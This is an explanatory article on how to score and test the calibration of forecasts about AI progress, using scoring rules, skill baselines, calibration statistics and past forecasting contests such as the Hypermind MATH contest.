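The logarithmic score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives a band zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if the result falls in that band. This could easily happen to someone who placed 20 chips and left one band empty. Organizers can prevent it by setting a minimum probability. A minimum of 1% limits the score to 4.6.

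### Why honest forecasts score best

All three rules are proper, but not every simple rule is. For example, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the band that occurred would reward them for claiming certainty. The invented forecaster would expect a score of 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.265 from an honest report, but 0.35 from putting all the probability on the most likely band.

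The Brier score over bands is proper for the same reason as the single-event score. A forecaster who believes the probabilities q but reports p has an expected score of Σ (p − q)² + Σ q(1 − q), which is lowest when every p equals its q. The ranked probability score is proper because it averages several single-event Brier scores. Reporting honest threshold probabilities minimizes the expected value of each of those scores, and therefore of their average.

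For the logarithmic score, the expected cost of reporting p instead of q is Σ q ln(q/p). This cost is never negative, because ln x is never greater than x − 1, and therefore

Σ q ln(p/q) ≤ Σ q(p/q − 1) = Σ p − Σ q = 0

The two sides are equal only when p and q agree on every band.

Properness leaves open which of two mistaken forecasts should get the better score, and the three rules often disagree about that.

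### Whether distance should count

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score in 1969 for forecasts of ordered categories. Allan Murphy showed the same year that it is strictly proper, and in 1970 he recommended using it at least alongside the Brier score when the categories have an order. In 2012, Constantinou and Fenton argued in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* that all nine earlier studies that scored football forecasts had used unsuitable rules. Football forecasters began using the ranked probability score after that.

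Their argument starts from the kind of scale. If the winning lottery number is 10, a guess of 9 is no better than a guess of 49, but if tomorrow's temperature is 10 degrees, a forecast of 9 is much better than one of 49. Football results are ordered too, since a team leading by one goal is one goal from a draw and two from defeat. Constantinou and Fenton invented five matches, each with two competing forecasts, and decided by general reasoning which forecast deserved the better score. Only the ranked probability score agreed with them every time. The two matches that separated it from all the other rules both ended in a home win:

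| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Brier score over bands | Logarithmic score (base 2) | Ranked probability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match 4, model A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.260 | 0.74 | 0.085 |
| Match 4, model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.260 | 0.74 | 0.125 |
| Match 5, model A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.455 | 1.00 | 0.126 |
| Match 5, model B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.335 | 0.86 | 0.163 |

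Match 4 is like the case of the swapped bands. Match 5 is harder to accept, because model A scores better despite giving the actual result a lower probability. Constantinou and Fenton defend this with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the home team will not lose. Model A gave a home defeat a 5% chance and model B gave it 35%, so A was the better guide for that bet.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects that one result can't show which forecast was better. In match 1, one model gives a home win a probability of 1, and a second gives it 0.9, with 0.1 for a draw. The home team wins, and Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first model. But if the true chances were 0.9 and 0.1, the second model was exactly right, and over enough such matches there would be a draw, to which the first model had given a probability of 0.

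Wheatcroft also finds the preference in match 5 arbitrary. In his version of the match, one forecast gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10 to a home win, a draw and an away win, and the other gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first has the better ranked probability score, but moving three percentage points of it from the draw to the away win would give the second the better score. For the gambler, he would add the home-win and draw probabilities together and score the resulting yes-or-no forecast separately.

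In his view, a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened, because the result reveals almost nothing about the chances of the other outcomes. The logarithmic score is the only proper rule for three or more outcomes that does this, apart from changes of scale. He supports the argument with simulations in which one forecaster always knows the true probabilities and another does not. He counts how often each rule gave the first a better score. One simulation took its probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches. The logarithmic score generally did best. The Brier score beat the ranked probability score when the forecasters were hard to tell apart, and the two scores did about equally well otherwise.

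In a simulation based on match 4, both models give a home win a probability of 0.60, so the ranked probability score separates them only by how often the away team wins. The frequency of draws is also evidence about which model is right. Because the score ignores it, the score needed many more matches to find the better model.

These results are weaker evidence against counting distance than they seem. The logarithmic score was bound to do well because one of the two forecasters knew the true probabilities. In that case, comparing logarithmic scores is the same as a likelihood-ratio test, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test separates two such candidates more efficiently. Real forecasters are all imperfect, and Wheatcroft largely leaves to future work the question of which imperfect forecasts to prefer.

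For graded AI forecasts, his answer to the gambler supports the ranked probability score. He would score a yes-or-no forecast separately if someone is going to use it, and people use every threshold probability in a graded forecast. For example, a reader who wants to know whether AI will reach human level cares about the 0.55. The ranked probability score is the average of the scores on these yes-or-no questions.

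The forecaster who expected a jump is the hardest case for this view. Suppose the benchmark is solved. Both forecasters gave that outcome 0.20, so both get a logarithmic score of 1.61, but the ranked probability scores are 0.294 for the first forecaster and 0.604 for the one who expected a jump. The second forecaster scores worse because they gave AI only a 22% chance of reaching human level, which it did, though this may seem unfair to someone who foresaw a possible breakthrough. The ranked probability score is the better choice when readers will act on the separate levels. The logarithmic score is better for finding out which of several forecasters predicted the whole distribution most accurately, provided there are enough questions.

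### Other rules that count distance

Counting distance does not require squared errors. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009) built families of proper scoring rules for ordered outcomes by applying other scoring formulas to cumulative probabilities. The simplest way to see the idea is to take each threshold as a yes-or-no question, score it with any proper rule, and average the results. With the logarithmic score, the invented forecast gets

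−(ln 0.80 + ln 0.55 + ln 0.80) / 3 = 0.35

The last 0.80 is the probability that the benchmark would not be solved. Swapping the two lowest bands worsens the score to 0.37. This version penalizes near-certainty at any threshold more heavily than the ranked probability score does. Jose and his colleagues also let the scorer include a baseline distribution, so the score measures improvement over a standard forecast instead of over equal probabilities.

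The Good Judgment forecasting tournaments, which began in 2011 with a competition funded by a US intelligence research agency, use squared errors for ordered categories. They split the categories at each boundary, calculate a two-category Brier score for each split, and average the scores. For the invented forecast, the splits are below or above 70%, 80% and 95%. Good Judgment uses Brier's original scale, so the result is 0.188, twice the ranked probability score. The tournaments then average the score over the days the question was open, so forecasters who reach a good answer early do better than those who wait.

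### Thresholds close together

The ranked probability score depends on where the question writer puts the thresholds, even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose a rival gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50 to the three levels. The rival was rightly more confident of human level, but also gave a 50% chance that the benchmark would be solved. With the result at 83%, the rival scores 0.121, worse than the first forecaster's 0.094.

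Suppose the question writer adds thresholds at 78%, 79%, 81% and 82%. Linear interpolation supplies both forecasters' probabilities there. Five of the seven thresholds now lie within four points of one another and ask nearly the same question, so the rival's advantage around human level counts five times. The rival's mistake about a solved benchmark still counts once, and the order of the two forecasters reverses:

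| Thresholds | First forecaster | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70%, 80%, 95% | 0.094 | 0.121 |
| Seven thresholds, equal weights | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| Seven thresholds, weighted by the range each covers | 0.103 | 0.110 |

The last row corrects most of the problem by weighting the thresholds. Each threshold gets a weight w, with the weights summing to one, and the score is Σ w(P − O)². Here the scale runs 39 points, from the current record of 60% to the ceiling of 99%, and each threshold's weight is proportional to the part of the scale that lies closer to it than to any other threshold. The 80% threshold covers one point and gets a weight of 1/39, while the 70% threshold covers fourteen and gets 14/39.

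Weights can also reflect how important each level is. An organizer who cares most about human level could give it half the weight and the other two levels a quarter each, which makes the first forecaster's score 0.121. Any such score stays proper if the organizer fixes the weights before the outcome is known, whereas an organizer who chooses them afterwards can make almost any forecaster look good.

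With more and more thresholds, weighted by the range they cover, the sum approaches an integral called the continuous ranked probability score:

∫ (P(x) − O(x))² dx

P(x) is the probability of a score of at least x, and O(x) is 1 for every x up to the result and 0 above it. With probability spread evenly inside each band, the first forecaster scores 3.5 and the rival 5.3. If a forecaster is certain of a single value, the formula gives the distance between that value and the result, so the units are percentage points. The first forecaster therefore did as well as someone who was certain of 79.5%. This version removes the arbitrary choice of thresholds, but it needs a full distribution, and with only three stated probabilities, much of it comes from interpolation.

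### Scoring ranges

Many AI forecasts consist of a median and a range. In her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a median of $110 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026. Her 20th percentile is $60 billion and her 80th is $300 billion, which together form a 60% interval.

For an interval from l to u that leaves out a share α of the probability, half on each side, the interval score is

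(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

In this case α is 0.4, so the multiplier is 5. If revenue is $200 billion, it falls inside the interval, and the score is the interval's width, 240. If revenue is $350 billion, it is $50 billion above the interval, and the score is 240 + 5 × 50 = 490. Someone who had given a 60% interval of $100 billion to $150 billion would score 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 on a result of $200 billion, which is worse than Cotra's 240. On a result of $140 billion, they would score only 50.

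Because of the multiplier, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end by $1 billion always adds 1 to the penalty, but it also subtracts 5 whenever revenue turns out higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher figure is more than one in five, so the upper end should be the forecaster's 80th percentile. By the same reasoning, the lower end should be the 20th.

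A quantile score does the same for one end of a range, or for a median. If x is the stated value of the quantile at probability t, and y is the result, the score is

- t × (y − x) if the result is at or above x
- (1 − t) × (x − y) if it is below x

For a result of $200 billion, Cotra's 20th percentile scores 0.2 × 140 = 28 and her 80th scores 0.2 × 100 = 20. Multiplying their sum by 5 gives 240, the same as the interval score. Her median scores 45, half its distance from the result. Averaging the quantile scores over all probabilities from 0 to 1 and doubling that average gives the continuous ranked probability score. It therefore makes little difference in principle whether forecasters state thresholds or quantiles.

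Both the interval score and the continuous ranked probability score depend on the scale of measurement. On a dollar scale, a forecast of $50 billion for a result of $60 billion scores as badly as a forecast of $290 billion for a result of $300 billion. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue or METR's time horizons, taking logarithms first is usually better. Organizers should announce the scale in advance as well, because it can change who wins.

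### Comparing the score with a baseline

A ranked probability score of 0.094 is not good or bad in itself. If the record had already stood at 82% in January, nearly everyone would have scored better than that. A skill score therefore compares a forecast with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast as good as the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

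For AI benchmarks, a natural baseline is the recent trend. Suppose the record on the invented benchmark rose 16 points last year, from 44% to 60%. The same gain again would take it to 76%. If the baseline is a forecast of 76% with no uncertainty, its threshold probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, and its score is 0.333. The forecaster scored 0.094, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.094/0.333 = 0.72.

That baseline is too easy to beat, since nobody who extrapolates a trend should be certain of the answer. If the errors in similar extrapolations have had a standard deviation of about 8 points, a normal distribution around 76% gives threshold probabilities of 0.77, 0.31 and 0.01. The baseline now scores 0.176, and the forecaster's skill falls to 0.47. That is still good, but a third of the apparent skill came from using an overconfident baseline.

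Some forecasts are so close to the trend that they can hardly show any skill. Cotra also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. When she wrote, the top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Another year of the same growth would give 169.5, and her median was 169. Judged by absolute error, her skill against the trend would be 0.33 if the index ended the year at 168 and −1 if it ended at 170, but neither score would be useful for judging her as a forecaster.

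The starting value of a baseline can also be wrong. In late 2024 the website AI Digest began a survey on AI progress in 2025, which included Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. The organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) later explained in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they had not known the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Against a baseline of no change, the median's skill is 1 − 20/47 = 0.57 if the baseline is the published 35%, and 1 − 20/37 = 0.46 if it is the correct 45%.

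A less obvious fault of skill scores is that averaging them across questions is not proper. Suppose the baseline forecast on a yes-or-no question is 20%. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no, so dividing by it makes the forecaster's errors count sixteen times as much after a "no". Someone who believes the chance is 50% gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 6%. Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem. Organizers who want a ratio can add up everyone's scores over many questions and then divide once, which makes the distortion small.

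Forecasting platforms often use other forecasters as the baseline. Metaculus rates AI models by differences between their logarithmic scores on the same questions and sets the rating of OpenAI's GPT-4o to zero. These ratings allow comparisons between models that answered different questions, though a rating of zero means only that a model forecasts as well as GPT-4o.

### The AI Digest leaderboard

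AI Digest published a leaderboard for its 2025 survey, but the organizers' main write-ups don't give the scoring formula. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, its researcher Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and made the resolution decisions, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

Epoch AI gives the range of published scores as roughly −6 to 2, which rules out raw Brier scores, ranked probability scores and interval scores, because none of these can take both signs. The average on the AI research benchmarks was −0.014 for respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 0.059 for those who expected it later. Averages so close to zero suggest that the leaderboard compares each respondent with the others, perhaps through differences in logarithmic scores or through errors divided by the typical error on each question.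 The lopsided range fits either method, since a forecaster can be much worse than the crowd but only somewhat better. Such a comparison would also suit a survey in which every question was optional and the units ranged from percentages to billions of dollars.

It is less clear how the method treats uncertainty. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, but most did not. On the RE-Bench question, 149 of 380 respondents gave a valid interval. The organizers must either have scored everyone on a single number or have assumed a spread for those who gave none. If they used only the single number, a confident respondent and one who was guessing would get the same score for the same median. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore evidence of good central estimates, but not necessarily of well-judged confidence.

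## Testing calibration over many forecasts

Proper scoring rules can rank forecasters but cannot show whether the outcomes are statistically consistent with a forecaster's probabilities, as *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) explains for weather forecasts. Checking this consistency requires a separate test and many forecasts.

One graded forecast cannot show calibration, even though it contains several probabilities. On the invented benchmark, a best score of 97% would reach all three levels, including the "solved" level, to which the forecaster gave a probability of 0.20. A best score of 65% would reach none of them. A calibrated forecaster should see each of these results one time in five, so neither would discredit the forecast. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster gave a level a probability of 0 or 1.

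### Grouping forecasts by stated probability

The most direct test uses every threshold forecast whose deadline has passed. The tester groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares the average probability in each group with the share of the group's capability levels that AI reached. A reliability diagram plots these shares against the stated probabilities, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal.

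The choice of groups can affect the result. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use a method that lets the data determine the groups. The tester starts with small groups and merges neighbours wherever forecasts with a higher probability came true less often than those with a lower one. Suppose AI reached 1 of the 5 levels given a probability of 20%, 3 of the 5 given 40%, 2 of the 5 given 60% and all 5 given 80%. AI reached fewer of the levels given 60% than of those given 40%, so the tester merges these two groups into one, with 5 of 10 levels reached.

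With few forecasts, the tester can skip the groups and compare the sum of the probabilities with the number of events that happened. Charles Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, did this for 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities added up to about 17.5 developments, and 11 happened. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was 2.5%. The average Brier score was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if the same probabilities were perfectly calibrated, so the score alone did not reveal that the community had expected too many developments.

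### Separating easy levels from hard ones

Opposite errors at different levels can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 levels a 50% chance of being reached. Half of them are "just below human level" on difficult benchmarks, and half are "fully solved" on easier ones. AI reaches 16 of the lower levels and 4 of the higher ones. The total is 20 out of 40, as forecast, but the forecaster was far too pessimistic about the lower levels and far too optimistic about the higher ones.

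The tester should therefore repeat the grouping for each level. The formal requirement is called threshold calibration. If Y is the outcome and P(t) is the stated probability that it will be at least t, then for every t

Pr(Y ≥ t | P(t)) = P(t)

If forecasts are calibrated, then among all those that give a 30% chance of reaching a score t, the outcome reaches t 30% of the time. Human level is a different score on each benchmark, so it makes sense to group graded forecasts by the name of the level instead of the score.

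Even threshold calibration leaves room for large errors. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows this with an example that has three ordered outcomes. The forecaster gives the highest outcome a 25% chance in four cases out of five, and it occurs in 25% of those cases. But those cases include two different forecasts, which divide the remaining 75% differently between the other two outcomes. The highest outcome occurs 10% of the time after one forecast and 70% of the time after the other. To detect this, a tester has to group cases by the complete forecast, and few people make the same complete forecast often enough. Resin and colleagues consider calibration in this strongest sense very hard to check, except for yes-or-no outcomes.

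Each split also leaves fewer forecasts per group. If there are too few to split by both level and probability, the tester can use an easier but weaker check, which compares the average probability for each level with the share of benchmarks that reached it.

### Intervals and histograms

Interval coverage tests how well forecasters judge their own uncertainty. About eight results in ten should fall inside 80% intervals, with as many misses above as below. Coverage alone is easy to fake, because a forecaster who answers "0% to 100%" on eight questions and gives intervals that are sure to miss on two others achieves exactly 80%.

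A histogram uses more of the information in each forecast. For each result, the tester calculates how much probability the forecaster had put on lower results. On the invented benchmark, the forecaster put 0.45 on scores under 80% and 0.35 on the next band. If the best score is 83%, linear interpolation adds a fifth of the 0.35 to the 0.45, giving 0.52, which is close to the middle of the forecast distribution. A tester who knows only that the score fell in that band can spread the result evenly from 0.45 to 0.80 in the histogram. If the forecaster is calibrated, the values from many forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the histogram is roughly flat.

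Other shapes suggest particular errors. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are biased. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Test | Steady underestimation of progress | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels given 20% | AI reaches 35% | AI reaches 35% |
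| Levels given 80% | AI reaches 90% | AI reaches 65% |
| 80% intervals | most misses are above the interval | too many misses on both sides |
| Histogram | results pile up near 1 | results pile up near 0 and 1 |

The two errors look the same among levels given a 20% probability. A tester who has only forecasts of hard levels can't tell the errors apart, so the tester also needs forecasts with high probabilities.

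Dillon's data include a clear case of overconfidence. He examined 16 numeric questions, arranging the scales so that one end meant faster progress or less safety. If the forecasts were calibrated, about four results would fall in each quarter of the distribution. From fastest to slowest, the counts were 8, 0, 2 and 6. Only two results fell in the middle half, which would happen with a probability of 0.2% if the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent. The misses were on both sides, so the main problem was that the distributions were too narrow, rather than biased towards slow or fast progress.

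Sixteen results can support about four bins at most. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate for large samples, but *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that small test sets need more care.

A flat histogram doesn't prove calibration either. Gneiting and colleagues simulate a chief forecaster who assigns each forecast at random to one of three assistants. One forecasts too high, one too low, and the third gives distributions that are too wide. Over 10,000 forecasts the errors cancel and the histogram looks flat. Someone who is too optimistic about AI coding and too pessimistic about AI mathematics could pass this test in a similar way, so each subject is worth testing separately when there are enough forecasts.

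### How little a small sample proves

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to one level on each of five unrelated questions. If the forecasts are calibrated, there is a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance that all five come true and a 6% chance that two or fewer do. If the true probability of each is only 60%, those chances are 8% and 32%. A perfect record is therefore some evidence of calibration, since it is about four times as likely in the first case, but a forecaster this overconfident will still have one about one time in thirteen.

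To plan a proper test, the tester chooses two error rates. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster and to require an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. If p is the stated probability and q is the true one, the number of independent forecasts needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

For p = 0.80 and q = 0.60, this gives 29 forecasts. The tester would reject calibration if 19 or fewer came true. A calibrated forecaster has a 4.9% chance of doing that badly, and a forecaster whose true rate is 60% has a 79% chance.

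| Stated probability | True probability | Independent forecasts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 29 |
| 80% | 70% | 109 |
| 5% | 10% | 150 |

Small errors in the probabilities of unlikely levels are especially hard to detect. A forecaster who says 5% when the true probability is 10% is wrong by a factor of two, but the tester needs about 150 such forecasts to have a good chance of noticing.

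### Levels and benchmarks that move together

Three levels on one benchmark do not count as three independent forecasts, because a high score reaches all of them and a low score reaches none. If m forecasts have equal variances and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number that come true is larger than for independent forecasts by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

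With three levels per benchmark and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. Each forecast carries 1/2.2, or about 45%, of the information of an independent one, so 30 forecasts, three for each of ten benchmarks, provide about as much information as 14 independent forecasts.

The correlation between two levels follows from their probabilities. If a calibrated forecaster gives the easier level a probability of a and the harder one b, it is

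√[b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))]

For the invented forecast of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, the average correlation across the three pairs of levels is 0.42, and the design effect is about 1.8. For the forecaster who expects a jump, the average is 0.91 and the design effect is 2.8, so the three levels provide little more information than one level would.

Ignoring the dependence between levels of the same benchmark can make an ordinary result look like a discovery. Suppose someone makes the invented forecast for 20 unrelated benchmarks. The expected number of levels reached is 20 × 1.55 = 31, but AI reaches 38. A tester who treats the 60 levels as independent calculates a standard deviation of 3.4. The excess of 7 is more than two of these standard deviations, so the tester concludes that the forecaster underestimated progress. The correct standard deviation is 4.6, so the excess is only 1.5 standard deviations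 and could easily be luck.

Results on separate benchmarks are also correlated, since one new training method can raise scores on all of them. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions would be equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.2 independent ones. Adding more questions would barely help, since even 1,000 would be equivalent to just under five. Dillon warns that such correlations weaken his result. With a design effect of 2.2, the 2.5% chance he calculated would rise to about 8%.

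In a year of unusually fast progress, many results will fall at the high end of their forecast distributions, even if the forecasters are calibrated over the long run. Forecasts from several years therefore test calibration better than the same number from one year. However, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) notes that forecast errors change over time. Forecasters who expected too little progress one year may overcorrect the next, and a test that pools both years could miss both errors.

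Linked questions can also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of forecasting 2025 US politics from 2023, with even odds on the presidential election. In AI, 20 questions might all depend on whether one new method works, again with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers 100% to each gets either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

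### Checks before the deadline

A mid-year calibration check that counts only resolved questions can make calibrated forecasts look too low, because questions can resolve to yes before the deadline but not to no. Suppose 100 calibrated forecasts each give a 20% chance that a different benchmark will be solved by December. If 11 of the benchmarks have been solved by the end of June, those are the only resolved questions, so events given a 20% chance will appear to have happened 100% of the time.

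In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities. At every check before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. The effect also appears in real data. Among 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 (1.7%) had deadlines after Lehmann collected the data. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

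The safest correction is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, including those that have already resolved to yes. But then a year-end forecast cannot be checked mid-year. The alternative is to keep the unresolved questions, estimate how many successes should have happened by now, and compare that number with the actual count.

If the chance of success stays constant over time, the estimate is simple. Let p be the probability of success by the deadline and t the share of the period that has elapsed. The probability of success so far is

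1 − (1 − p)^t

At the halfway point, t = 0.5. The chance of no success in the whole year is 1 − p. Since the year has two equal halves, the chance of no success in the first half is the square root of 1 − p.

| Level | Probability by the end of December | Expected by the end of June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just below human level | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Human level | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Fully solved | 0.20 | 0.11 |

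The mid-year probabilities add up to 0.99. Someone who made this forecast for each of 20 benchmarks should therefore expect AI to have reached about 20 levels in total by the end of June. Comparing the June count with the 31 levels expected by December would make the forecaster look too optimistic.

AI progress is uneven, which weakens the adjustment's assumption of a constant rate. If developers release most of their best models in the autumn, fewer levels will have been reached by June than the adjusted forecasts imply, even if the original forecasts are right. The assumption is particularly doubtful for hard levels, since the record score usually has to pass through the lower levels before it reaches one such as 60%. Suppose that solving the benchmark takes two successive steps, each with the same constant rate. A 20% chance by December then implies a 6.5% chance by June, not the 11% that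 the adjustment gives.

Asking for mid-year probabilities at the start avoids the assumption. The invented forecaster gave human level a 35% chance by the end of June, which happens to be close to the 33% in the table. Lehmann also thinks it is better to spread forecasts over time.

Dillon's date questions show how much the correction can matter. With unresolved questions included, the community seemed, if anything, to have expected too much, though the sample was very small. It had given five of the 41 developments at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis, and only two had happened. The seven resolved questions alone suggested that AI was progressing faster than expected, because six of them had resolved earlier than the community's median date.

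### Disagreement before any outcome is known

Some overconfidence is visible before the outcomes are known. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions. Half asked for probabilities and half for ranges that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised yearly reminders until 2030, but he found this problem within three months.

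In one question described in *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025), readers gave ranges for the share of other participants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would outscore in a well-known programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be, even though anyone could have answered "0% to 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions.

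The minimum number of people who must be wrong can be calculated from their ranges alone. The number who are right can be no higher than the largest number of ranges that contain the same possible answer. Suppose five people give these 90% intervals for the invented benchmark: 60–70%, 62–75%, 72–85%, 80–95% and 88–98%. No score lies in more than two of them, so at least three people will be wrong.

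A group of calibrated forecasters could be unlucky on a single question, but that explanation fails over many questions. If, on a fifth of the questions, at most half the ranges can contain the answer, then average coverage can reach 90% only if every range on the other questions contains the answer. If more than a fifth of the questions are like this, average coverage cannot reach 90%.

This check can't show which readers are overconfident, because some of them may have excellent ranges. Agreement doesn't show that the ranges are right either, since everyone might give the same wrong range. The check is still useful for surveys about distant dates, because nobody can measure actual coverage for years.

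Threshold probabilities allow a similar comparison. If one person gives 90% to each of ten levels and another gives 20% to each, the first expects nine levels to be reached and the second expects two. Whatever happens, the errors in their two totals will add up to at least seven levels.

### From low levels to high ones

A forecaster's good record on easy levels only partly supports their forecasts of hard ones. Results showing whether AI reached human level on a benchmark can test the forecaster's probabilities for that step, but not their probabilities that AI will solve the benchmark once it has reached human level.

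Suppose someone makes the invented forecast for 20 benchmarks, and AI reaches human level on 11 of them, exactly as expected. The forecast implies that AI should also solve 36% of those 11, or about four. But any number from two to seven would be unsurprising, so the test of the second step is weak even when the first step matches the forecast exactly.

A bad record at one level predicts a bad record at a higher level more reliably than a good record predicts a good one. If AI reaches human level on only 3 of 20 benchmarks, it can have solved at most 3, or 15%. A forecaster who gave "solved" an average probability of 30% was therefore also too optimistic about that level.

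*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written at RAND, argues that calibration on benchmark questions may not transfer to questions about AGI. A forecaster may do well on precise, short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a particular exam by 2025, but badly on a vague, distant one, such as when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. No AGI forecast has resolved, so calibration on such forecasts cannot be checked directly. AI researchers know the subject but may lack forecasting skill, while superforecasters have the skill but may not know the subject, and no evidence shows whose opinion should count for more.

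People can test in stages whether calibration on short, precise questions carries over to questions about AGI. The two kinds of question differ in the time they cover, the difficulty of the level and the way they resolve, and a series of graded forecasts can vary one of these at a time. For example, forecasters can give probabilities for the same level after one, three and five years. If their 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time after one year but only 65% of the time after three, readers have a reason to discount their ten-year forecasts and some idea of how much to discount them. The RAND review recommends holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and tracking several capabilities instead of a single threshold.

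Existing evidence on longer forecasts is mixed. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found a significant tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes" on both Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. It also notes that few public, scored forecasts cover more than about a year. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav found that forecasts on a given question were more accurate closer to its resolution, though lower accuracy doesn't imply worse calibration. Between questions, the advantage of a shorter range was unclear on Metaculus and absent on PredictionBook. People may choose easier questions when they ask about the distant future, so comparing different questions can hide the effect of time.

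The reply is a good reason to prefer forecasters with good records on intermediate levels to those with no record, but not to take their AGI probabilities at face value. The last stage remains untested, and the distance to it is hard to judge from the earlier stages. The RAND review points out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

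## How forecasts settled by published numbers turned out

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions that Steinhardt's group had released earlier that year. The best AI system had scored 6.9% on it, while computer-science students had scored between 40% and 90%.

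### The MATH contest

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

According to Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any system would pass 20% on MATH. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise places most of the forecast probability between 5% and 20%. The forecasters had expected a score just over 50% in June 2025, but a system reached that level three years early. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside their 90% intervals. If the intervals had been calibrated and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

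Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, considers whether the forecasters were careless. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. But Eli Lifland, whose own MATH forecast also failed, said the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026. The 50.3% scored in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

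The measured error depended partly on chance. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic, although the forecasters would have been just as unprepared for the jump to 50.3%.

The following round went much better for some forecasters. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that Steinhardt published his own distributions in July 2022 for the scores of June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, and MMLU reached 86.4%, at his 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus community gave similar forecasts and did marginally better. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5% in mid-July, and the result again fell far outside its distribution, though its MATH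 forecast was reasonably accurate. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that anyone was calibrated, but they show that forecasters could do much better than Hypermind with the same published information.

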